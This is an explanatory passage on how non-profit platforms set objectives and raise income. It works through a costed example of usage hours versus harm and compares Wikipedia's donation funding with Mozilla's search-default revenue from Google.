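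Non-profit status removes the owners' claim to profit, but the organisation still has to cover its costs. Suppose the platform in the example has fixed costs of £28 million a year. It can cover them at any level from 2 to 14 hours. A non-profit that aimed to minimise harm would choose 2 hours and cause £4 million of harm. One that measured its success by how much people used the platform could choose 14 hours and cause £196 million of harm, far more than the profit-maximising company. A non-profit therefore needs a charter that states its objective, and team metrics that match that objective.

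A platform that serves a public purpose also needs income that does not depend on the behaviour it wants to avoid. A non-profit runs Wikipedia largely on donations and without advertisements, so it gains little from keeping readers on the page. The Mozilla Foundation, also a non-profit, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, but most of that company's income has long come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine. Mozilla has no outside shareholders, yet it still has a financial interest in sending its users to a search page that carries advertisements.
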